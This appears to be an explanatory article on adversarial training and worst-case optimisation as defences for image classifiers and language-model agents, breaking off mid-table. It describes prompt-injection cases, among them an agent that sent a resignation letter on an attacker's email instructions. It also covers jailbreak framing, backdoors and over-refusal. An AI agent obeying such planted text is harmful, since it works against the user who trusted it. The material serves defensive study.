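# Adversarial training and robust optimisation as defences against manipulation of AI systems

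## Manipulated AI systems and the idea of training against attack

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to manipulate. Developers search for attacks that make the model misbehave, then train it to behave correctly under those attacks. The method is based on robust optimisation, the mathematics of choosing the solution whose worst outcome, over a stated set of possibilities, is best. Researchers worked out how to combine the two on image classifiers in the 2010s. Developers now also use adversarial training on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and on agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them read email, browse the web or make payments for a user.

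One such agent works inside ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, and can view pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which the user asked this agent to draft an out-of-office reply. An attacker had sent the user an email containing instructions to write a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive. The agent came across the email during its task, treated the instructions as authoritative and sent the letter instead of writing the out-of-office reply. The attacker was a language model that OpenAI had trained to find such weaknesses, and the company used the discovery to harden the agent.

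The agent remained capable throughout. It read the mail, wrote a letter and sent it to the right person, which is close to what its user needed, but it did so for somebody else's purpose. The intended goal (what the developer and user mean the system to do) is separate from the attacker's goal, and achieving one does not rule out achieving the other. The agent could have sent the resignation and also written the out-of-office reply, or it could have done neither. Testing a defence therefore requires checking both whether the system achieves the intended goal and whether it carries out the attacker's.

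### Three kinds of manipulation

The adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to make a model err, is the oldest of the three in the research literature on deep networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that the image classifier AlexNet had labelled correctly and changed the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. AlexNet then labelled every altered picture in the paper's illustration as an ostrich. The intended goal was still to give each picture its original label, since what it showed had not changed.

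A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The wording can be quite ordinary. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports a successful attack in which the prompt was a request for a document on making disruptive materials, presented as background for a spy thriller.

The resignation letter belongs to a third kind, indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in data that an agent will read. Nasr and colleagues distinguish it from jailbreaking by whose intentions the attacker subverts. A user who jailbreaks a model works against its designer, whereas an outsider who injects instructions works against the user, who has done nothing wrong and may never learn of the attack.

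Outside researchers have also found injections that work on deployed systems. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that security researchers reported to the company in 2025. It reads like a routine follow-up about a corporate restructuring, but it also says that the recipient's "assistant tool" has full authorisation to look up an employee's name and address and submit them to an external system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails about a new-employee process. OpenAI compares such messages to social engineering, the tricks people use to deceive office staff. It doubts that a filter placed in front of the agent will usually catch them, because spotting one is about as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

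### Where refusal works and where it does not

A refusal is a complete defence against a jailbreak, because the user does not get the forbidden thing they asked for. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes the order of trust behind this. The company trains its models to give system messages the highest priority, followed by developer instructions, user requests and text returned by tools. When a user's request breaks a safety policy in the system message, the model should refuse.

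With an injection, the same ranking leads to different behaviour. The malicious text is in a tool's output, which ranks lowest, and the user's higher-ranked request is legitimate. If the agent refuses, the user goes without an out-of-office reply, and the attacker has disabled the agent with one email. The agent should ignore the planted instructions and finish the job.

An AI system cannot simply ignore every instruction it finds in outside text. Willison's note on an earlier OpenAI paper about the instruction hierarchy, *23rd April 2024* (Willison, 2024), highlights the paper's point that some instructions in untrusted text are harmless and that refusing them all may serve users worse. For example, a user who asks an agent to pay a bill wants it to use the amount and payee given on the bill.

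### Measuring attacks and defences

A defence can stop an attack by also stopping the system from doing legitimate work, so researchers report at least two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker achieves their aim. Benign utility is how often the system completes legitimate tasks when nobody attacks it. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) standardised both measures for agents. Its test environment simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank. It contains 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, each of which pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. The paper also adds utility under attack, the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without any side effect that the attacker wanted.

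Debenedetti and colleagues hand-wrote small programs that check the state of the simulated mailbox or bank account after the agent has finished. A second language model could have done the grading with less work, but an injection that hijacked the agent might also hijack the grader.

Results from 2026 show why one number will not do. *CT0* (2026), which presents a transformer model for cybersecurity, reports an experiment on 32 AgentDojo tasks with two fixed injection attacks:

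| Guard on the agent | Attacks that succeeded (of 64) | Benign tasks completed (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 23 |
| S1 | 4 | 13 |
| S2 | 2 | 22 |

Both guards look good in the middle column, but S1 lost the user ten tasks out of 23. S2 blocked slightly more attacks and lost almost no tasks, though a difference of one task in 32 is too small to be meaningful. A simple pattern-matching filter in the same experiment stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent using it finished only 18 of its 64 user tasks under attack, compared with 42 without a guard.

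Another weakness of the filter's perfect score is that both attacks were static, meaning that they were written in advance and did not respond to the defence. An adaptive attack is designed for the defence under test, or refined against it. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates adaptive injections, shows the difference this can make. Even without protection, DeepSeek-v4-Pro resisted the static attack fairly well, with an ASR below 10%. A defence called PIGuard reduced the ASR to 0.0%, but utility in the absence of attack fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. The adaptive attack then succeeded in 8.2% of cases against the defended model, more than the static attack had managed against the undefended one. An ASR therefore means little unless the reader knows how hard the attacker tried. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have ASRs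 near zero.

The strength of an attack depends partly on the attacker's access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters, can observe its internal states, and can compute exactly how a small change in the input would change the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Nasr and colleagues further divide black-box access by whether the attacker also sees the scores the model assigns to each possible output or only the final text.

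Keeping a model's parameters secret gives limited protection because attacks transfer between models. Szegedy and colleagues found that many adversarial examples made for one network also fooled others, even networks trained on different images. An attacker can therefore build a substitute model, use full access to it to create adversarial examples, and then use those examples against the original model.

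Red-teaming means attacking a system on its developer's behalf to find its failures before someone else does. Both people and other models can do it. A developer's red team normally has better access than outsiders. For example, OpenAI's automated attacker could read the Atlas agent's private reasoning, which the company does not disclose to users.

### Why ordinary training leaves the gap

Developers usually train a model by showing it examples, measuring its error on each as a number called the loss, and adjusting the model to reduce the average loss. An input that almost never occurs in the data adds almost nothing to this average, so a model can fail on it completely and still score well on average. That may be acceptable when inputs arrive by chance, but an attacker can deliberately choose the inputs on which the model fails.

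A small table from *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, Sniedovich's tutorial on worst-case decision-making, illustrates the difference. It shows the payoffs of three options under five scenarios, and nobody knows which scenario will occur. The last two columns give each option's average payoff, with the scenarios weighted equally, and its worst payoff.

| Option | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Scenario 5 | Average | Worst |
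|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 5.6 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 5.4 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 6.2 | 3 |

Someone choosing by average payoff would pick C, but someone who expects an opponent to choose the scenario would pick A, because its worst payoff is 4 and C's is 3. Choosing A lowers the average payoff by 0.6, which is worthwhile only if there is an opponent or the bad scenario would be very harmful. In adversarial training, the options are candidate models and the scenarios are the inputs an attacker could supply.

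For neural networks, the gap between the average and worst cases is far wider than in this table. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" around ordinary images, which random sampling rarely hits. They tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. One small network made no errors on its training digits when they added random noise of size 0.1, but it misread every digit after deliberately chosen changes averaging 0.058. Even with random noise of size 1, which left the digits hardly readable to a person, the classifier got 51% of them right.

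In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation for why small changes to an image can fool a network. A network adds up thousands of weighted pixel values. If an attacker raises or lowers every pixel slightly according to the sign of its weight, the changes all push the sum the same way. Their total effect grows with the number of pixels, whereas random changes mostly cancel out.

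The explanation also implies that training on randomly disturbed images should give little protection, and Goodfellow and colleagues tested this. Their ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits. Training with two types of random noise gave error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, while training on attacks computed against the current network at each step reduced the error rate to 17.9%. This is some of the clearest evidence that the protection comes from training on attacks rather than on harder data in general. The defence was still only partly successful against one fairly simple attack, and when the trained network did err, its average confidence was 81.4%.

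Language models have the same gap. Early prompt injections could be as crude as instructions for AI agents inserted into a Wikipedia article. OpenAI says they worked because the models had not been trained in such a hostile environment.

### A short history

The mathematician Abraham Wald brought the worst-case principle into statistical decision theory around 1940 as the maximin rule, which ranks options by their worst possible outcomes. As Sniedovich recounts, it went on to dominate robust optimisation. By 2004, spammers were defeating simple learned filters by padding their messages with innocent words. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep networks had the weakness too, and first tried to fix it by mixing a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the training data, but their method of finding the examples was slow. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues made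 the training practical with a faster method. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) cited Wald and wrote attack and defence as a single worst-case problem, in which the attacker looks for the most damaging change within a stated limit and the trainer adjusts the model to reduce that damage. When attention moved to language models, researchers carried over the automated attacks that had worked so well on images. Nasr and colleagues judge that these attacks transferred badly. They report that one prominent method needs 500 rounds of 512 queries each to produce a suffix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and that skilled people working by trial and error routinely do better.

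### What the trainer has to know already

An adversarial training example consists of an attack and the correct response to it, and somebody has to supply that response. With images, this takes almost no work. Goodfellow and colleagues describe their procedure as copying labels from nearby points. A picture of a 3 with imperceptible changes is still a 3, so the trainer reuses the old label. The method teaches the model to keep giving an answer the trainer already has, but it doesn't supply the correct answer when the trainer lacks one.

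It takes work to determine whether a language model responded correctly. Trainers often have another language model judge the response, but these judges can be wrong, which OpenAI lists among the pitfalls of teaching a model whose instructions to follow. It also warns of over-refusal, where the model learns to turn down harmless requests because refusing earns a good safety score. To address these problems, OpenAI built training tasks simple enough for a short program to grade. For example, a task might instruct the model to answer only "Yes" or "No", then give it a message that tries to get it to say something else.

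In the resignation case, the right response is clear because the user wanted an out-of-office reply and plainly had not asked to resign. Real requests are often less specific. If the user had told the agent to go through the inbox and do whatever was needed, it would have been harder to tell whether an email asking for some action was an attack. OpenAI advises users against such broad instructions. *AutoDojo* reports a similar pattern in its banking tasks. With no defence in place, attacks on the model Gemini-2.5-Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user had left the choice of action open and 13.9% when the user had specified the task fully, though both figures come from a small number of cases. Before training a model on open requests, a trainer has to decide how much an email may legitimately ask of the agent, because the correct response depends on it.

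## Specifying the attacker and writing the worst-case objective

Developers cannot optimise a system to resist manipulation until someone specifies which manipulations count. Security researchers call this specification a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and treats it as part of the defence. Without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often impossible to refute, because its defenders can dismiss any successful attack as one they never meant to stop. The claim may also be too easy to refute, because a critic can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and count the changed label as a successful attack.

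Capabilities include both what the attacker can change and how much they can change it, so the trainer has four choices to make. Here is one way to make them for an image classifier and for an email agent like the one that sent the resignation letter.

| Choice | Image classifier | Email agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may change | The pixels of a picture | The text of an email the agent will read |
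| By how much | Each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range | No agreed limit |
| What the attacker knows | Everything, including the model's parameters | Often very little, though a careful test assumes more |
| What counts as failure | Any wrong label | The agent does what the attacker wanted, or abandons the user's task |

### Making the four choices

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists six capabilities an attacker of a predictive model might have, including control over some of the training data, over the model's parameters and over the trained model's inputs. Both columns of the table assume the attacker controls only the inputs. An attacker who can also tamper with the training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour later. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, points out that the success rate of a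 backdoor and the damage done by an adversarial patch measure different risks, so results against these attackers are not comparable.

Specifying how much an attacker may change an input requires a measure of distance and a budget, usually written ε. For images, researchers most often limit the largest change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ norm). A pixel normally has 256 levels of brightness per colour, so a budget of 8/255 allows eight steps up or down. Limiting the total change across all pixels (the ℓ1 norm) leads to attacks that alter a few pixels a great deal. In the example images in *Lecture 11* (Cevher, 2023), the ℓ∞ attack is hard to see and the ℓ1 attack is obvious.

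*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for setting a budget. A budget reflects practical limits on an attacker, who may need to go unnoticed. It also makes the test informative, since an attacker with no limits can usually get past any defence.

Between full access to a model and none, there are grey-box cases, such as when an attacker knows the model's architecture but not its parameters. Defenders usually plan for full access even when they expect less. Schwinn and colleagues connect this to Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if its design becomes public.

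*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) separates untargeted attacks, which succeed if the classifier gives any wrong label, from targeted attacks, which succeed only if it gives a particular wrong label. An attack by injected email is normally targeted, because the sender wants the agent to send a specific letter or make a specific payment. NIST calls the result an integrity violation if the system produces what the attacker wants, and an availability breakdown if the email only makes the agent give up.

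### The objective

With these choices made, Mądry and colleagues could write the goal of training as a single expression:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The objective is easiest to read from the inside out. Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, θ is the model's weights (the parameters that training adjusts) and L is the loss. The attacker adds a change δ to x, chosen from the set S of allowed changes. For the classifier in the table, S contains every δ that changes no pixel value by more than 8/255. In robust optimisation, S is called an uncertainty set.

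The maximum over δ is the inner problem, where the attacker searches for the change that most raises the loss on a given picture. The symbol 𝔼 denotes the average of those worst losses over pictures drawn from the data distribution 𝒟. Trainers never have the whole distribution, so they average over a sample. The minimum over θ is the outer problem of finding the weights that make this average as low as possible.

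The attacker chooses a separate δ for each picture after seeing the weights. The maximum assumes that the attacker finds the worst change, whatever they would need to know to find it, so the expression has no separate term for knowledge. The objective is less pessimistic than it looks because it averages over pictures, which the attacker can alter but not choose. Other objectives take the worst case over whole data distributions instead.

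If training brings the value close to zero, the model resists practically every attack in S, including attacks nobody has invented yet, which is the formula's advantage over a list of known attacks. But the maximum is hard to compute. Schwinn and colleagues note that finding the true worst case is NP-hard in most practical settings, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Any attack the trainer finds, for instance with the step-by-step search called projected gradient descent, shows only that the worst case is at least that bad.

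The loss is also an imperfect measure of the failure it stands for. Training needs a quantity that changes smoothly, so the formula uses a loss such as cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right label. Cevher gives an example with four possible labels and a picture of a dog. One attack makes the model give 49% to dog and 51% to cat, which is an error, with a loss of 0.71. Another makes it give 26% to dog and 24%, 25% and 25% to the other labels. The model still answers "dog", but the loss is 1.35. An attacker who maximises the loss will therefore choose the second attack, even though only the first causes an error.

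Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, use this substitution to explain why adversarial training has produced less robustness than people hoped. Cevher's lecture presents an alternative in which the attacker maximises the margin by which a wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's, while the trainer still minimises the ordinary loss.

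### A linear classifier by hand

If the model is simple enough, the inner problem can be solved exactly. For example, a classifier might read three numbers between 0 and 1, multiply them by the weights 2, −1 and 0.5, and add the results. It answers "yes" if the total is positive and "no" if it is negative. The input (0.6, 0.2, 0.8), for which "yes" is correct, scores 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.4. This is its margin, which measures how far the score is on the correct side of zero. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), is 0.22.

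Now suppose an attacker can change each number by up to 0.3. The attacker increases the loss most by lowering the first and third numbers, which have positive weights, and raising the second, which has a negative one. The input becomes (0.3, 0.5, 0.5) and the score becomes 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.35. The answer is still right, but the loss has risen to 0.53.

The attacker gains the same amount on every input. The absolute values of the weights add up to 3.5, so a budget of ε cuts the margin by 3.5 × ε, provided the numbers have room to move:

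| Allowed change per number | Worst-case margin | Worst-case loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | 0.22 | Right |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.53 | Right |
| 0.5 | −0.35 | 0.88 | Wrong |

The answer flips when the attacker's budget exceeds 1.4 / 3.5 = 0.4. The attacker can choose from infinitely many changes, but the trainer doesn't need to try any of them, because one subtraction gives the worst case. Robust training of a linear model should therefore increase the ordinary margin without letting the weights grow so much that the attacker's gain exceeds the increase in the margin.

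*Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) notes that exact formulas for the inner maximum exist for some convex losses (bowl-shaped, with no separate local dips) but generally not for others. Deep networks have no such formula, so the trainer has to search for the maximum.

### Training on the worst input found

Training lowers a loss by computing its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moving the weights a small step the other way. In adversarial training, the loss to lower is the maximum the attacker can cause, and the attacker's best change may shift every time the weights do, so it isn't obvious how to compute the gradient.

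Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, lets the trainer ignore how the worst input shifts as the weights change. The form that Mądry and colleagues use requires a compact set of allowed changes (for pixel changes, one that is bounded and includes its edges) and a loss whose gradient with respect to the weights exists and varies continuously. If there is then a single worst input, the gradient of the maximum loss equals the ordinary gradient at that input, with the input held fixed. The trainer can therefore find the worst input and take a normal training step on it.

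For the linear classifier, with the attacked input held at (0.3, 0.5, 0.5), one gradient descent step of size 1 on the logistic loss changes the weights to about 2.12, −0.79 and 0.71. This raises the worst-case margin from 0.35 to 0.59 and lowers the worst-case loss from 0.53 to 0.44. The theorem applies exactly here because none of the weights is zero, so the attacker has only one best move.

Deep networks meet the conditions only approximately. Many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so the gradient jumps at zero. Mądry and colleagues expect this to cause no trouble, because training will almost never land exactly on a jump. More seriously, the search for the worst input may stop at a local maximum, a change worse than its neighbours but not the worst in S. Mądry and colleagues argue that a training step computed there still helps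 against an attacker confined to that part of S. But *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that if the search has done very badly, the gradient can take training in the wrong direction.

The third condition is that the worst input be unique. Mądry and colleagues wrongly claimed, as a corollary, that when several inputs tie for worst, the gradient at any one of them still gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which a step in that direction raises the worst-case loss, however small the step is.

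Cevher, one of them, teaches a simpler example. The model has a single weight w, the attacker chooses δ between −1 and 1, and the loss is w × δ, so the worst loss is the absolute value of w. At w = 0, every δ gives the same loss. If the trainer picks δ = 1, the gradient is 1 and a gradient descent step pushes w below zero. The attacker then switches to δ = −1, and the worst loss is higher than before. The mistake in the corollary's proof was to infer that because moving along the gradient raises the worst loss, moving against it must lower it.

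Ties do less harm when the loss is convex in the weights. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a version of the theorem for this case, in which the gradients at tied inputs, and any weighted averages of them, are all valid subgradients. Subgradients generalise the gradient to functions with corners. Methods that follow them with shrinking steps still reach the minimum, even if some steps increase the loss. This guarantee does not cover deep networks, because their loss is not convex in the weights.

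It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Latorre and colleagues built a training method that accounts for many worst inputs at once. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it gained robustness faster early in training. But the usual method still performed better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling signals inside a network, and they say current theory cannot explain why. The case for basing each training step on the worst input found therefore rests on experiments at least as much as on the theorem.

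Adversarial training may not converge even when the inner problem is solved exactly. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, modelled training as a game in which the attacker and trainer take turns making the best reply to each other's last move. They proved that these alternating replies may never converge, even for a linear classifier, although the game has a single equilibrium at which the classifier is robust.

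### How large to make the set

Mądry and colleagues refer readers to *Robust Optimization*, the 2009 textbook by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, for the decades of work behind the objective. The field developed from problems in engineering, finance and logistics, where a planner knows some quantity only roughly and wants a plan that works for every value in a set, which means satisfying infinitely many constraints. Researchers usually look for one ordinary problem with the same solution, called the robust counterpart. For the linear classifier, subtracting 3.5 × ε from the margin produced such a problem.

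Researchers have always had trouble choosing the set of perturbations to defend against. If the set is too small, the solution may fail just outside it. Stickers on a road sign may alter a few pixels by far more than 8/255, and a model trained only against small changes across the whole image has no guarantee against them. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe resistance to small pixel changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

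If the set is too large, the solution becomes overcautious. Mądry and colleagues criticise an earlier defence whose reported accuracy was 70% when an attacker could change pixel values by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker with a budget above 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could do well, and the test must have used a weak attack. Training against a set that large would teach the model to ignore its input. In the linear example, the classifier's worst-case loss at a budget of 0.5 is 0.88, while a classifier with all its weights at zero has a loss of 0.69. Minimising the worst-case loss would therefore favour the zero-weight classifier, even though it treats every input alike.

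### Why text has no neat set

For an email agent, the hard part is choosing S. Two of the other three choices are manageable. The attacker controls the text of a message, and programs like those in AgentDojo can check whether the attack succeeded.

A trainer could adapt the method used for images by letting the attacker use any email with the same meaning as some original, but this requires a distance between texts that is small when their meanings are close. Schwinn and colleagues point out that norms and edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, do not capture meaning. Deleting one word from "Do not pay this invoice" reverses its meaning, while a good paraphrase may share hardly any words with the original. A person or another language model could judge whether two texts have the same meaning, but the attacker could then exploit the judge's mistakes.

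An attack on text may have no original to stay close to. With a picture, closeness matters because it preserves the correct label. A jailbreak doesn't need to resemble an original prompt because, as Rando and colleagues explain, the developer wants the model never to produce certain content, whatever the prompt. The author of an injected email can also write it from scratch.

The other option is to allow any text at all. A length limit makes this set finite but still very large, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different texts of only 20 tokens. The texts also don't all have the same correct response. All pictures within 8/255 of a picture of a cat share its label, but some emails contain bills the user wants paid, so an agent trained to ignore every email would be overcautious in the way robust optimisation predicts.

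Trainers therefore tend to replace S with a list of attacks that people or programs have already found. The maximum over a list is easy to compute, but any guarantee then covers only those attacks. Rando and colleagues judge that no one can formally analyse or quantify the security of any existing defence for language models.

Rando and colleagues, like Schwinn and colleagues, want researchers to spend more effort on narrower problems with measurable success, such as jailbreaks that only add a prefix of fixed length. Rando and colleagues also present the opposing view, that the pixel budget was only ever a simplified stand-in and researchers are right to go straight to the unbounded attackers that real systems face. Both kinds of work seem necessary, but only the narrow kind produces results that can be compared across defences. Researchers have not solved robustness to small pixel changes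 after more than a decade, even though the set of allowed changes is exactly defined.

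## Adversarial training step by step on an image classifier

For small changes to pixels, the worst-case objective leads to a short training loop. Mądry and colleagues set the pattern in 2017, and later work has mostly adjusted the settings. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used typical ones on CIFAR-10, whose small photographs show ten kinds of object such as cats, ships and trucks. With those settings, the loop runs as follows:

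1. Draw a batch of labelled pictures from the training data, usually 1,024 or 2,048 of them.
2. Add a random change to each picture, within the limit of 8/255 per pixel value.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move each pixel value by 2/255 in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. If a value is now more than 8/255 from the original, move it back to the limit. Also keep it within the range a picture can have.
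5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until they have run K = 10 times.
6. Take an ordinary training step on the altered pictures with their original labels, then return to step 1 with the new weights.

Steps 2 to 5 are the attack, projected gradient descent (PGD). The name is confusing because the attack climbs the loss, which amounts to descending its negative. In symbols, one attack step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

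where α is the step size, 2/255, and Π is the projection, the move back to the limit in step 4. For example, a pixel with a brightness of 100 out of 255 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If it starts at 95 and the loss keeps rising with brightness, six steps take it to 107. The seventh would take it to 109, so the projection puts it back at 108. Ten steps of 2 cover 20 levels, which is enough to cross the allowed range from any starting point.

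An ordinary training step runs the batch forward through the network once to get the loss, and backward once to get the gradient. Each of the ten attack steps needs its own forward and backward pass, so an adversarial training step takes 11 such rounds. It uses less than 11 times the compute of an ordinary step, because the attack needs gradients only for the pixels and not for the weights. Bartoldson and colleagues count an ordinary step as about three forward passes and an attack step as about two. By that count, the loop above uses as much compute as 23 forward passes, just under eight times an ordinary step, and the variant they used takes 27, or nine times.

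### One attack step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, replaces this search with a single jump. The trainer computes the gradient once, at the original picture, and moves every pixel the full distance ε:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

For a linear classifier, this jump finds the worst case. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the pixels change, so the direction that increases the loss fastest at the original image may be a poor one 8/255 away. PGD recomputes the gradient after each short step, so it can change direction.

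PGD could still get stuck at a local maximum, and Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters. They ran the attack on a few pictures, from 100,000 random starting points around each. The runs produced many different changes, but nearly all raised the loss by a similar amount. They conjectured that a network that resists PGD would also resist other gradient-based attacks. They could not rule out rare, more harmful changes that such searches do not find.

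They then trained a network on CIFAR-10 against 7-step PGD with a bound of 8/255. Its clean accuracy (the share of unaltered test pictures it labelled correctly) and its robust accuracy (the share it still labelled correctly under a given attack) were as follows:

| Attack at test time | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

With ordinary training, the same kind of network reached 95.2% on unaltered pictures. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they have held up well in later testing. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. A model by Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04% there, compared with 0.0% for an ordinarily trained network.

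The network also has to be large enough, because a boundary that keeps a whole box of altered pictures on the right side is more complicated than one that only separates the originals. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks ended up giving every picture the same label, even though ordinary training made them accurate classifiers.

### How one-step training collapses

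Training against FGSM takes about two rounds of passes per step instead of 11, so researchers have tried hard to make it work. Mądry and colleagues found that it gave no robustness against PGD at large bounds. Wong and colleagues (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, got it to work by starting FGSM from a random point in the allowed set. Their model scores 43.21% on RobustBench, almost as high as Mądry and colleagues' model, which uses a larger network.

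The method is fragile, though. If the attack step is too large or the schedule for the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) is unsuitable, robust accuracy against PGD can suddenly drop to 0%, even on the training pictures. Wong and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) plots a run in which it happened around the 13th epoch (pass through the training data). Accuracy against 10-step PGD collapsed while accuracy against FGSM jumped.

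When those two curves move apart, the network has learned to defeat the attack it trains on without becoming robust. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes this to gradient masking, in which the gradient stops being a useful guide to harmful changes, so FGSM misses them. Anyone who measures only FGSM accuracy will see it improve just as the defence fails. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend occasionally running PGD on a small batch of training images and stopping training when accuracy against it collapses.

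Other methods try to prevent the collapse. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes several, including GradAlign, which keeps the gradients at the original and altered pictures similar, and N-FGSM, which makes larger changes and drops the projection. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares N-FGSM with 10-step PGD training on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. At the smallest of four bounds, robust accuracy was 22.7% with N-FGSM and 23.8% with PGD. At the largest, it was 0.0% with N-FGSM and 4.1% with PGD. One-step training can therefore come close to PGD when the bound is small, but it becomes riskier as the bound grows.

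Trainers can also save computation with "free" adversarial training, which uses the gradients from one backward pass both to change the picture and to update the weights. *SORA* (2026) describes it among the earlier methods for speeding up training. The version on RobustBench scores 41.47%.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

PGD training fails more slowly, through overfitting. Networks trained in the ordinary way can usually fit their training data completely without getting much worse on new pictures. But in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice and colleagues (2020) found that after a certain point in adversarial training, the loss on attacked test pictures rises while the loss on attacked training pictures keeps falling.

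*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* shows a typical case of robust overfitting in a network trained against 10-step PGD. The network's robust accuracy on test images jumped at the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 100, then declined as training continued. Robust overfitting produces a growing gap between accuracy on training and test images under the same attack, whereas catastrophic overfitting produces a gap between accuracy under a weak attack and under a strong one.

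The remedy, called early stopping, is to keep an earlier version of the network. In one CIFAR-10 experiment by Rice and colleagues that limited the overall size of the change (its ℓ2 norm), early stopping lowered the error rate under attack from 31.1% to 28.4%. They also found that plain PGD training with early stopping was as robust as the best methods of the time. Some of the reported gains from newer methods may therefore have come from comparing them with a baseline that had trained for too long.

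The trainer should not use the test pictures to decide when to stop, because the final score would overstate the network's robustness. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a common arrangement. The trainer sets aside 1,024 training pictures, attacks them with 40-step PGD after every epoch, and keeps the version of the network that does best on the attacked pictures.

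### Balancing accuracy and robustness with TRADES

A classifier can fail under attack in two ways. It makes a natural error if it already misclassifies the unaltered image, and a boundary error if it classifies that image correctly but changes its answer within the allowed bound. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, used this split to design a loss called TRADES. The best model by Bartoldson and colleagues has an error rate of 26.29% under attack, made up of 6.32 points of natural error and 19.97 points of boundary error.

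TRADES has one term for each kind of error:

$$L(\theta,x,y) + \beta\,\max_{\delta\in S} D\big(p_\theta(x),\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture. In the second, p is the list of probabilities the network gives to the possible labels, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two such lists differ. The attacker now looks for the change to the picture that moves these probabilities furthest from those for the original, and the trainer penalises that difference, which in effect pushes the network's decision boundary away from the data.

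The weight β sets how much the trainer cares about stability compared with accuracy. With β at zero, the formula is ordinary training. Raising β should make the network more robust and less accurate on unaltered pictures, but the best value depends on the network. Wu and colleagues tried several on a vision transformer, a type of network that divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate:

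| Weight β | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
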